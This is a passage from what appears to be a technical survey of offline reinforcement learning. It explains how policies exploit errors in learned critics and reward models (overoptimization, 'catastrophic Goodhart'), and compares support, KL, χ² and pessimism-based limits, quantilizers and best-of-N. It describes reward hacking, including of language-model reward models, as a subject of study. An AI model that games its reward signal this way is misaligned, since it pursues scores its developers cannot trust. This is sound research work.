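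Better weights move the centre only gradually. If the right-hand side has 75% of the weight, the actor's centre is half a metre to the right. Moving it within 10 centimetres of the recorded path takes 95% of the weight. With equal numbers of records on each side, this requires an advantage gap of λ ln 19, or about 2.9λ. The ideal policy π* stays within the support of β, but the bell curve fitted to it can be centred on an action outside that support. The actor's loss does not depend on the critic's value for that action.

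Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this mismatch in AWAC. They trained a simulated runner on data collected for several different tasks and estimated the ideal weighted policy in one state. That policy had several peaks, and the centre of AWAC's bell curve was far from all of them.

They suspected this might explain why mixed data hurt performance. With data collected for the task itself, AWAC scored a total of 355.5 across four simulated bodies. Adding data from other tasks lowered this to 276.4, even though all the original data remained. IQL's total fell from 360.3 to 284.8. A humanoid could learn to stand from any one of the standing, walking or running datasets, but not from all three combined.

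The bell curve was not the main cause. Performance collapsed when more flexible distributions replaced it, so Cetin and colleagues concluded that its simple shape helps to regularize the actor. But larger networks substantially improved results on the mixed data. Averaging two good actions can fail badly at an obstacle, but in many movement tasks the average of similar actions works well enough.

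CRR reduces the problem by using a mixture of five bell curves. To choose an action, Wang and colleagues also draw several from the trained actor and favour those with higher critic values. This generally improved performance, but it adds another way for the critic's errors to affect the choice.

### Milder constraints and repeated steps

Recent work has tried to let the actor improve further while keeping in-sample training stable. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) began *ACTIVE* by testing why IQL-style methods need such cautious settings. They found that early errors in Q can carry over into V and then spread through the targets. The critic's values can become far too high even though training never evaluates an unrecorded action, and a higher τ makes this worse. On one AntMaze dataset, the critic of a related in-sample method diverged at a mild setting without other forms of regularization,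 and sometimes even with them.

An overfitted V also weakens the actor's training. If V(s) matches the Q-value of every recorded action, all the advantages are zero and all the weights are 1, so training reduces to plain behaviour cloning.

ACTIVE trains several V functions and uses the lowest estimate in the critic's targets. This lowers the target where the estimates disagree, which counters the errors that would be selected with a high τ. Chen and colleagues prove that this penalty reduces the effect of the initial errors, but their proof assumes that the policy behind the value estimates is fixed, which isn't true in real training.

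ACTIVE trains its actor both to maximize the critic's value for the actor's own actions, as DDPG+BC does, and to copy recorded actions, each with a weight. It strengthens the copying when the average log-probability of recorded actions falls below a target and weakens it otherwise. The critic still trains only on recorded actions, but the actor can now move toward unrecorded actions that the critic overrates. Chen and colleagues report more stable training and better policies than earlier in-sample methods on D4RL.

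Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, take several small improvement steps by training a chain of actors. The first stays close to the data, and each later one stays close to the actor before it. With a fixed critic and the exact formula for π*, these small steps would give the same result as one larger step. For example, two steps with λ doubled multiply β by exp(A/2λ) twice, which equals multiplying it once by exp(A/λ). Any difference therefore comes from approximations, such as the bell curve, or from using a different rule in the later steps.

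Choi and colleagues found the clearest gains with TD3+BC, where the exact equivalence doesn't apply. They compared one actor with a chain of four on the nine locomotion datasets used in their study, and varied the total step size, which sets how strongly the critic's values count against the pull toward the data:

| Total step size | One actor, mean score | Four actors, mean score |
|---|---|---|
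| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

A poorly chosen step size does less harm with the chain, although Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between the ranges after seeing the results. The moving reference point may not be the reason for the gain, since the average score was 0.73 points higher when they kept the later actors close to the first one instead. Another possible reason is that the first actor, whose actions enter the critic's targets, takes only a quarter of the total step and so stays closer to the data.

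With IQL critics, the first actor was trained by weighted regression, and each later actor was trained to raise the critic's value while staying near its predecessor. The extra steps helped on one Hopper dataset with mixed behaviour. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single step of weighted regression kept its high returns at a total step size of 1.5, while the returns of longer chains collapsed. The later actors were not directly constrained to stay near the recorded actions, and expert data give a critic little evidence about other actions.

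## Can an actor that stays within the data still exploit its critic?

It can, because a critic can be wrong about recorded actions too. Suppose the log contains three actions for some state. The behaviour policy β takes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the critic gives them values of 0, 1 and 2. The first two values are correct, but the third action's true value is 0.

Weighted regression with exact fitting, which makes the probabilities proportional to β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ), follows the critic more closely as λ falls:

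| λ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Critic's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

The critic's score rises all the way down the table. The true value rises at first, because the actor replaces the worthless first action partly with the good second one. It falls once λ drops below about 1.1, as the third action takes over, and at λ = 0.5 the actor does worse than if it had copied the log. Optimizing a learned score past the point where the true objective starts to fall is called overoptimization, and it happens here even though the actor takes only recorded actions.

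A support constraint with a threshold of 0.05 permits all three actions, so an actor that maximizes the critic's value would take the third every time and earn nothing. A threshold of 0.2 would exclude the third action and leave the best one available. But this works only because the critic overrates the rarest action. If it had overrated the first action instead, any threshold that excluded that action would also have excluded the good one.

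### Lucky outcomes

The simplest source of such errors is chance. Suppose a state offers 100 gambles and one safe action that always gives a reward of 1. Each gamble wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 2, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The log contains one attempt at each gamble. About ten will have won, and a critic that fits the log exactly assigns those ten a value of 10. The chance that none won is less than 1 in 37,000, so the actor almost always chooses a gamble with an expected reward of −0.8 over the safe action.

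More records of each gamble would solve the problem, which is consistent with the BCQ paper's lemma that exact values require accurate outcome frequencies. With ten attempts at each gamble, about seven of the 100 would still average more than 1. With 100 attempts at each, the chance that any gamble would average more than 1 is about 0.04%.

IQL averages over each action's outcomes separately, but this is only a partial defence because the average can include only outcomes that are in the log. The average is correct if there is no sampling error, which Kostrikov and colleagues assume when they describe the simpler objective that IQL builds on. With one attempt per gamble, there is nothing to average, so Q is 10 for ten of the gambles and −2 for the other ninety. Their expectile at τ = 0.9 is 4, whereas correct Q-values would give −0.8. Bootstrapping then makes every action that leads to this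 state look attractive.

A neural network can do some of the missing averaging by generalizing. If it represents the 100 gambles similarly, it predicts roughly the average of all 100 for each one, which is close to −0.8. This protection depends on the network giving similar actions similar values, so a network flexible enough to reproduce every record loses it.

Even unlimited data does not help some methods. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict which action came before a given return, and the user then asks it for a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this approach on a small gambling problem. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the log contains both equally often, a third of the records with a return of 1 come from the gamble, however large the log is. A policy that copies those records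 earns −0.17 on average. CQL, whose critic is trained on the losses as well as the wins, learned to take the safe action every time.

Paster and colleagues also note that most offline benchmarks, including the simulated robots and the Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a method works when outcomes depend partly on luck.

Even a log of mostly good behaviour can mislead the actor. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the best action always earns a reward of 0.5 and each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time. An inferior action that appears once in the log has a 25% chance of a recorded average of 1, which makes it look better than the best action. The paper proves that choosing the action with the highest recorded average can lose almost 0.3 in reward per decision,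 even if the best action makes up more than 90% of the log. This holds for logs of any size from 500 records up, because a larger log can still contain an action recorded only once.

The paper analyses pessimism as a remedy, which scores an action by a low estimate of its value where data are scarce. It subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. If the penalty is 1/√n for n records, an action that earned a reward of 1 the one time it was tried scores 0, while an action that earned 0.5 each of the 100 times it was tried scores 0.4. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same principle.

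A support threshold cannot show whether the critic's estimate for an action is reliable, because it applies to the action's probability under the behavior policy β, while reliability depends on how many times the action was recorded. An action with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in a log of 100 records and about 10,000 times in a log of a million, but the threshold treats both cases the same.

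### Repeated training on the same log

Chance puts errors into the critic, and repeated training can then teach the actor to seek them out. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, call this iterative error exploitation. Most offline methods alternate between training a critic for the current policy and improving the policy against that critic, always with the same log. Let e(s,a) be the error the critic makes at a single step, so that its estimate satisfies

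Q̂(s,a) = r + γ · (average Q̂ of the next state and action) + e(s,a)

Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume for simplicity that e is the same for every policy, which is roughly right if the errors come mainly from the log. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + average of [e(s₀,a₀) + γe(s₁,a₁) + γ²e(s₂,a₂) + …]

where s₀, a₀ are the starting state and action and the rest of the sum follows the policy's path. The sum has the same form as a return, with errors in place of rewards. Training the actor to maximize Q̂ therefore trains it to collect errors along with rewards. Suppose the critic has an error of 0.2 in one state, and γ = 0.9. A policy that passes through the state once gains at most 0.2 in the critic's estimate. A policy that learns to stay there gains 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, even if the state pays nothing.

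The critic's errors tend to be larger where there is less data, so each round of improvement can draw the policy further from the behavior policy β and toward larger errors. One-step learning stops after one round, and its critic evaluates only β, which stays where data are plentiful.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 15 by 15 grid. The top right corner gives a reward of 1 per step. The squares along the left and bottom walls give −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a single visit has a 31% chance of producing a positive reward. The behaviour policy β moves optimally with probability 0.2 and at random otherwise, and the dataset contains 100 runs of 100 steps. The algorithm is given the true effect of every move, so all its errors come from estimating rewards. A KL penalty keeps each new policy near β.

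In the run shown, the policy was best after one round of improvement. Later rounds spread the overestimated rewards across the grid, and the policy got worse. The behaviour policy gives every move a substantial probability in every square, so a support constraint with a low threshold would not have ruled out any move.

They then changed only the behaviour policy, replacing its optimal moves with the worst possible ones, which head toward the bottom left. Several rounds of improvement now did much better than one. The log contained more visits to the noisy squares, which made the reward estimates for those squares more accurate. The values of the new behaviour policy also carried less information about the distant reward, so a single round of improvement had little information to use.

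A larger experiment tested whether the actor's own training causes the overestimation. It used policies saved at several points during training on HalfCheetah data from a partly trained policy. For 1,000 recorded state-action pairs, the critic's estimates were too high compared with the returns from actual runs. New critics were then trained from scratch to evaluate the same policies, using a separate log collected by a copy of the behaviour policy. These critics did not have the same upward bias, although their squared errors grew as the policies moved further from the behaviour policy.

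This control shows that a policy far from the data is harder to evaluate, even for a critic that had no part in its training. But only the critic that the policy was optimized against systematically overestimates its value. The new critics had both fresh data and fresh starting parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from reusing the log and how much came from updating the same network throughout.

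The next table compares one-step learning with five full rounds of improvement and with the usual method of alternating small critic and actor updates. All three use the same KL penalty and number of actor updates. Each entry is the total D4RL score for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

| Source of the data | One step | Five rounds | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 224.5 | 169.7 | 177.0 |
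| Partly trained policy and expert | 306.5 | 271.2 | 284.5 |
| Random policy | 20.8 | 34.1 | 31.1 |

One-step learning was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, the alternating version often began to learn and then collapsed.

Random data are the exception, where repeated improvement does better than one-step learning. As in the second grid, such data cover many actions, which keeps the errors small, and the behaviour policy's values are a poor guide to finding a better policy. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random HalfCheetah data with data from the partly trained policy, a small share of the latter was enough to put one-step learning ahead.

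These results don't show that one-step learning is best in general. The repeated versions in the table lacked common safeguards such as a second critic or a penalty on the critic's values. One-step learning also did far worse than IQL in the larger AntMaze mazes. Planning over many steps spreads errors along with useful information, so the better choice depends on which has the larger effect in a given log.

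Evaluating only the behaviour policy does not make a critic safe to maximize, either. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, independently found that a one-step method could match more complex ones on some D4RL tasks. But they also show a case where a critic trained this way, without further protection, gave similar values to every action in a state, so that small errors determined which action looked best. Their method therefore trains the critic to keep the values of unrecorded actions below a high estimate of the return β could achieve from the same state.

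### Tighter constraints for training than for use

An error in a training target spreads to earlier states and recurs in later rounds of training, while an error in the final choice of action does harm only when the agent makes that choice. This suggests keeping the policy that supplies the critic's targets close to the data and allowing more freedom to the policy that will eventually act.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Constrained Evaluation Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first tried this in a small maze where a quarter of the moves are random. The log held 99 runs by a random policy and one by an expert. An actor with a KL penalty learned values close to optimal, but it still chose poor actions far from the goal. The values there were low, so the penalty outweighed the differences between them and the actor mostly imitated the random policy. Taking the action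 with the highest value under the same critic gave an optimal policy.

Their method trains two actors against one critic. The first has a strong constraint, and only its actions enter the critic's targets. The second has a milder constraint and never influences the critic, but it is the actor used after training.

They tested the idea with TD3+BC on nine locomotion datasets, varying the weight on the critic's value from 2.5 to 100. With a single actor, the critic's values exploded at some of these weights on five of the datasets. With two actors, they kept the first actor's weight at 2.5 and varied only the second's. The second actor beat the first on seven datasets. On five, it still did so at weights that would have destabilized the critic in ordinary training.

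The second actor still needs some constraint, because the critic remains inaccurate far from the data. In the three-action example, relaxing the constraint from λ = 1 to λ = 0.25 reduces the true value from 0.38 to 0.05 even though the critic never changes. A stable critic makes a milder constraint possible, but it is hard to tell how mild it should be from a fixed log alone. Xu and colleagues found the useful weights by running the policies in the simulator.

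Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of actors that similarly limits which actor affects the critic's targets, using only the first actor's choices to compute them. In a separate check, the first actor stayed closer to the recorded next actions than TD3+BC's single actor did, while the last actor in the chain moved further away. For total step sizes above 1.5 and up to 10, the last actor scored an average of 9.13 points more than the first. Between 12 and 20, it scored 0.23 points less, so the extra freedom no longer helped. Choi and colleagues caution that the distances from the recorded actions don't show whether either critic was more accurate.

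*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also treats the targets separately. It proposes computing them with next actions whose values are less uncertain, so that smaller errors enter the critic.

### Unfamiliar states

Most of the constraints so far apply to actions in states that the log contains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agent may end up in other states. An imperfectly constrained actor may take an unfamiliar action that leads to one, or a gust of wind or a person may push the agent into one. The task may also start somewhere new, or a familiar action may have an unusual result. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) likewise notes that random outcomes can lead to unfamiliar states even when the agent takes only familiar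 actions.

Suppose a side grip tips the cup over once in 500 attempts, and the log contains 300 attempts. There is a 55% chance that the log contains no tipped cup. An arm that uses the same grip 10,000 times will tip the cup over about twenty times. If the log has no tipped cup, it gives no probabilities for β in that state, so there is no basis for a support constraint, and the actor's choice depends on how its network extrapolates. One bad action can then lead to a state even further from the data.

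This failure differs from exploitation of the critic, since an actor can extrapolate badly even if the critic is perfect in every recorded state. Both problems can occur together in methods such as BCQ, which use the critic to choose among candidate actions every time they act. In an unfamiliar state, both the candidates and their scores are extrapolations.

Mao and colleagues looked for such states by training several methods on HalfCheetah data from a partly trained policy and an expert. They ran each trained actor for 50,000 steps and compared the states it visited with 50,000 from the log. CQL and TD3+BC both reached states outside the recorded ones, and a critic trained with unlimited practice assigned those states extremely low values. The comparison relied on a two-dimensional map of the states, which can distort distances. The simulated robot moves almost deterministically, so these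 departures probably came more from the actors' choices than from random outcomes.

Their method, SCAS, trains the actor to return to familiar states. For each recorded state s and the state s' that followed it, training takes three steps:

1. It adds random noise to s, which produces a state that is probably not in the log.
2. The actor chooses an action there, and a learned model of the environment predicts the next state.
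3. Training adjusts the actor to bring that prediction closer to s', with more weight if the critic rates s' well above s.

Two earlier methods, SDC and OSR, also train the actor to recover, but they draw it toward familiar states regardless of those states' value. They also depend on CQL's penalty to control unfamiliar actions. When Mao and colleagues removed that penalty, the critics' values diverged early in training, while the values under SCAS stayed close to the actual returns. Mao and colleagues prove that in a tabular problem, a policy within the support of β maximizes the recovery term when the term is applied without noise. This helps explain why the term also discourages unfamiliar actions.

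With the same settings for every dataset, SCAS totalled 410.8 on AntMaze, compared with 392.4 for IQL, 289.2 for SDC and 185.2 for OSR. In another test, Mao and colleagues added noise to the trained actors' actions for varying numbers of steps. SCAS scored higher than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC at every level of disturbance and lost less of its performance.

The noise in SCAS's training produces states near the recorded ones, so it prepares the actor mainly for small departures from the data. *RAD* (2025) tests larger ones. Its method finds promising states in the data and steers the agent toward them. In one experiment, the researchers removed a whole region of an AntMaze environment from the training data and then started the agent there. RAD performed better than the methods it was compared with, though it too needs a way from the unfamiliar region back to a recorded state.

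A recovering agent still depends on the critic. SCAS uses the critic's values to decide which familiar states to return to, so an overrated state can attract a recovering agent just as an overrated action attracts an ordinary actor. Performance was worse when Mao and colleagues gave the values no influence on this choice. It was also worse when they made the influence very strong, which they attribute to a noisier training objective.

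## What does each kind of closeness to the data guarantee?

An actor that takes only recorded actions can still exploit its critic, and the amount of harm depends on the kind of closeness the constraint enforces. Let the critic's error e(a) be its score for action a minus the action's true value. A good critic has a small average error over the actions the behaviour policy β chooses. The actor π chooses differently, so the critic's average error over π's choices can be much larger.

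Suppose β chooses equally often among 1,000 actions. Every action is truly worth 0, and the evaluator scores 999 of them correctly but gives the last one a 10. The average error under β is then 0.01. The table gives the highest probability that an actor can put on the overrated action under each limit:

| Limit on the actor | Probability of the overrated action | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Copies β exactly | 0.1% | 0.01 |
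| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| χ² at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.96 |
| KL at most 2.30 | 43% | 4.3 |
| Support only | 100% | 10 |

An actor whose density ratios are at most 10 has a χ² of at most 9, because χ² equals its average density ratio minus 1. Its KL is at most ln 10, or about 2.30, because KL is its average log-ratio. But an actor can stay within either limit and still use one action far more than ten times as often as β does.

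A support constraint gives almost no protection here. Any threshold below 0.001 permits all 1,000 actions, so an actor that maximizes the score takes the overrated one every time. A threshold of ε keeps the density ratio below 1/ε, because π(a|s) is at most 1 and β(a|s) is above ε. But with 1,000 actions, that still lets the average error grow up to a thousandfold. With continuous movements, this growth has no limit, since the actor can concentrate on an ever narrower range of movements inside the support.

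All these limits assume that the average error relative to the truth is small. A close fit to the log does not ensure this, as the example of 100 gambles tried once each showed, and bootstrapping can add further errors.

### Capping the density ratio

If no density ratio exceeds C, the actor's average absolute error is at most C times β's:

Σ π(a|s)|e(a)| = Σ β(a|s) · [π(a|s)/β(a|s)] · |e(a)| ≤ C · Σ β(a|s)|e(a)|

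The same argument applies to any harm that β rarely causes, even if the score doesn't include it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this idea to design an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks β's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to β's probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses each action in the top tenth ten times as often as β does and never chooses the rest. In general, its density ratio to β is at most 1/q. If β's trades cause a crash once in 10,000 days, the trades of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 cause one at most once in 1,000 days.

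Best-of-N, which draws N candidates from β and keeps the one with the highest score, has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times β's probability of taking it. The density ratio is therefore at most N.

The cap limits good actions as much as overrated ones. If the action with a score of 10 really were worth 10, an actor with a cap of 10 could take it only 1% of the time and would earn 0.1 on average instead of 10.

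### The χ² bound

A limit on χ² gives a guarantee in terms of the spread of the errors. Write w for the density ratio and ē for the average error under β. The actor's average error exceeds β's by

Σ β(a|s) · [w(a) − 1] · [e(a) − ē]

Subtracting ē changes nothing, because w − 1 averages to zero under β. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of w − 1 is √χ², and that of e − ē is the standard deviation of the errors, so

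increase in average error ≤ sd(e) · √χ²

In the example with 1,000 actions, sd(e) is 0.316. A χ² limit of 9 therefore allows an increase of 0.95, which accounts for the 0.96 in the table. An error that all the actions share does not contribute to this increase.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies robots that plan by searching for actions that a learned reward model scores highly. It proves that no smaller bound holds if only the spread of the errors is known. The increase reaches the bound when the evaluator overrates each action in proportion to w − 1, so the actions the actor has moved toward most are the most overrated. An actor that follows the evaluator's scores can produce something close to this pattern.

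The bound also shows when selection is certain to help. The true value rises by at least the gain in score minus sd(e) · √χ². For best-of-N, χ² follows from the winner's rank u, which runs from 0 for β's lowest-scoring choice to 1 for its highest. A single draw has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. All N draws rank below u with probability u^N, so the winner's density ratio at rank u is N·u^(N−1). Averaging the square of this ratio and subtracting 1 gives

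χ² = N²/(2N−1) − 1 = (N−1)²/(2N−1)

If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| N | χ² | Average gain in score | A true gain is certain if sd(e) is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 2.51 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.15 |

With an error spread of 0.8, taking the best of 4 raises the true value by at least 0.12 on average, while taking the best of 16 could lower it by 0.39. The gain in score grows very slowly with N, but √χ² grows roughly as √(N/2), so for any fixed error spread, a large enough N removes the guarantee of improvement. These figures describe the worst case. If the errors and true values are independent and normal, drawing more candidates keeps raising the true value on average.

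Bakshi and Bose also work out which policy has the best guarantee. If the errors are spread at least as widely as the scores, no way of selecting actions is certain to improve on β. If the errors have a smaller spread σ, the best guarantee comes from density ratios of the form

w(a) = max(0, [score(a) − c]/λ)

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the policy that maximizes the average score minus (λ/2) · χ². The best λ is the one for which λ√χ² equals σ, so a larger error spread calls for a milder preference for high scores.

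### Why a KL limit can fail

Suppose an actor moves 1% of its probability to an action that β takes once in a million times. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.08

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. That is less than half the 0.19 nats it costs to pick the better of two candidates. The χ² divergence is about 100. If the evaluator overrates the rare action by 1,000 and every other score is correct, the average error is only 0.001 under β but 10 under the actor.

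The danger comes from very rare, very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this danger depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for financial returns. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

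Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under β. An actor can then choose a high threshold t and take actions whose errors exceed it with probability 10/t:

| Threshold t | Probability under β | Probability under the actor | Increase in average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | About 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

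Raising the threshold makes the KL divergence as small as one likes, while the average error stays just as high. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve any average score with almost no KL divergence. If the true values are light-tailed, such a policy gains almost nothing in true value, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. A χ² limit would exclude both actors in the table, but the χ² bound is useless if the tail is so heavy that the errors have no finite standard deviation.

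When errors are light-tailed, a limit on KL does limit the average error. For normally distributed errors, shifting the whole distribution achieves a given increase in the average with the smallest KL, and a shift of m standard deviations requires m²/2 nats. A KL of 0.08 therefore allows an increase of at most 0.4 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

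That result depends heavily on independence. In one example, the true values have a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores options exactly, except those with true values between −1 and 1, whose scores carry random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The score is right on average for every true value, and the errors are light-tailed. Yet an option that scores 10 almost certainly has a true value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, because options truly worth 10 are far rarer. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore leaves the true value at no more than about 1.

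Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language models. The larger one's scores looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 responses from an ordinary chat model. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so it offers no way to exploit the reward model while staying close to the chat model. These results suggest light-tailed errors, although a stronger search might find worse ones. The tests did not include critics, whose values can grow very large through bootstrapping.

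### What pessimism adds

Even a χ² limit allows large errors if it is loose. Pessimism instead makes the actor pay for uncertainty when it chooses. Suppose each action has a margin b(a) at least as large as the evaluator's error, and the actor takes the action with the highest value of score minus margin. This pessimistic score never exceeds the true value. For any alternative action a*, it follows that

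true value of the chosen action ≥ its pessimistic score ≥ pessimistic score of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2b(a*)

If the log contains enough data to estimate a good action's value to within 0.05, the actor's choice is at most 0.1 worse than that action. This holds however much the evaluator overrates other actions, as long as their margins are wide enough to cover the errors. An actor that simply maximizes the score lacks this guarantee, because its loss also depends on the error for whichever action it picks.

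This kind of guarantee is called single-policy coverage because the log has to cover only the policy that the actor is compared with. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) credit earlier theory for it, by Jin and colleagues and by Rashidinejad and colleagues, who wrote *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Methods without pessimism typically need data that cover every policy the actor might choose. The coefficient C in BEAR's bound similarly depends on the worst-covered policy that the constraint permits.

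Calculating a reliable margin for every response a language model could give is hard. Huang and colleagues show that a χ² penalty can serve the same purpose, because √χ² limits how much the average error can grow as the policy moves away from β, here the language model before optimization. CQL's penalty also lowers the actor's value in proportion to χ².

A KL penalty lets the policy put far more extra probability on high-scoring actions than a χ² penalty does. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies β's probabilities by exp(score/λ), as in weighted regression. With a χ² penalty, the density ratio rises only linearly with the score. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the density ratio can reach about 22,000 under the KL penalty but at most 11 under the χ² penalty.

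Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. The behaviour policy takes a common action, worth 0.5, half the time. There are two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and everything else is worth 0. With 100 comparisons between pairs of actions, β takes each rare action 0.5% of the time, so there is about a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. The reward model may then confuse the two rare actions and give the worthless one a score of 1. The two penalties have these effects:

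| λ | KL: probability of the worthless rare action | KL: true value | χ²: probability of the worthless rare action | χ²: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3.5% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2.2% | 0.49 |

Strengthening the KL penalty helps at first, but strengthening it further makes the actor copy more of β's worthless actions. Even with the best λ, the actor earns only about 0.42. The data contain plenty of evidence that the common action is worth 0.5, and the χ² penalty lets the actor use that evidence.

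Their method, χPO, changes one line of a common algorithm that trains a language model directly on preferences. It combines the χ² penalty with a KL penalty, which the derivation requires for technical reasons. Huang and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall relative to any policy π* is at most of order √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for π*. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping it the same against a policy with ten times the C takes ten times as many. In the example, C is 2 for the common action and 200 for each rare one, so 100 comparisons are enough to compete with the common action but not with the rare one worth 1.

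The guarantee has practical limits. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best penalty strength also depends on C and on the policies' true values, which are unknown. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose that strength from the data.

### How far best-of-N falls short

Best-of-N uses the same number to control two different things. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a good response, but it also weakens the limit on the density ratio. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate the cost of this compromise. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the evaluator's root-mean-square error under β is ε, and π* has coverage C as before. Apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

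C/N + ε√N

With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.17 for N = 16 and reaches its lowest value, 0.11, at about N = 54. By N = 10,000 it rises to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of ε√C, which is about 0.014 here. They also construct problems in which best-of-N fails to meet this standard, however many candidates it draws. Best-of-N comes close to the standard if N is well chosen and π* never uses a response much more often than β does.

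Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the χ²-penalized policy without training a new model:

1. It draws N responses from the language model and scores them.
2. It finds the value c for which the average of max(0, [score − c]/λ) over those responses is 1. These numbers are the estimated density ratios.
3. It draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio. If it accepts none of the N new responses, it returns one more random draw.

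The penalty strength λ now limits overoptimization, and N affects only how accurately the method samples from the intended policy. The guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as N grows, and with the right λ it matches the best possible order. The method needs somewhat more samples than best-of-N at its best setting, and choosing λ again requires knowing ε and C.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this method is too conservative in practice, because a limit on the whole distribution treats all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They instead subtract a separate uncertainty estimate from each response's score. The estimate is the prediction error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical responses. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of plain best-of-N fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at N = 512.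 With the uncertainty penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The penalty offers little protection when the prediction error is low for a response whose score is too high.

### Small changes over many steps

The bounds so far apply to one choice at a time. Over a long task, a modest limit on each choice can allow a very large change in the whole sequence. Suppose β chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the actor always takes the first. The density ratio of the actor to β is only 2 at every step, but the actor follows the same path every time, while β follows it about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰).

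If something goes wrong only at the end of that 20-step path, the log probably contains no example of it. The quantity 1 + χ² multiplies from step to step, so a χ² of 1 at each step becomes about a million for the whole path. KL adds from step to step, so ln 2 at each step becomes about 13.9 nats.

The density ratio for a whole path is often more pessimistic than necessary. If the state depends only on the latest action, the actor reaches each state at most twice as often as β does, however long the task is. For an evaluator that scores single steps, the relevant comparison is how often the actor and β each reach a given state and take a given action there.

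### Limiting where the actor goes

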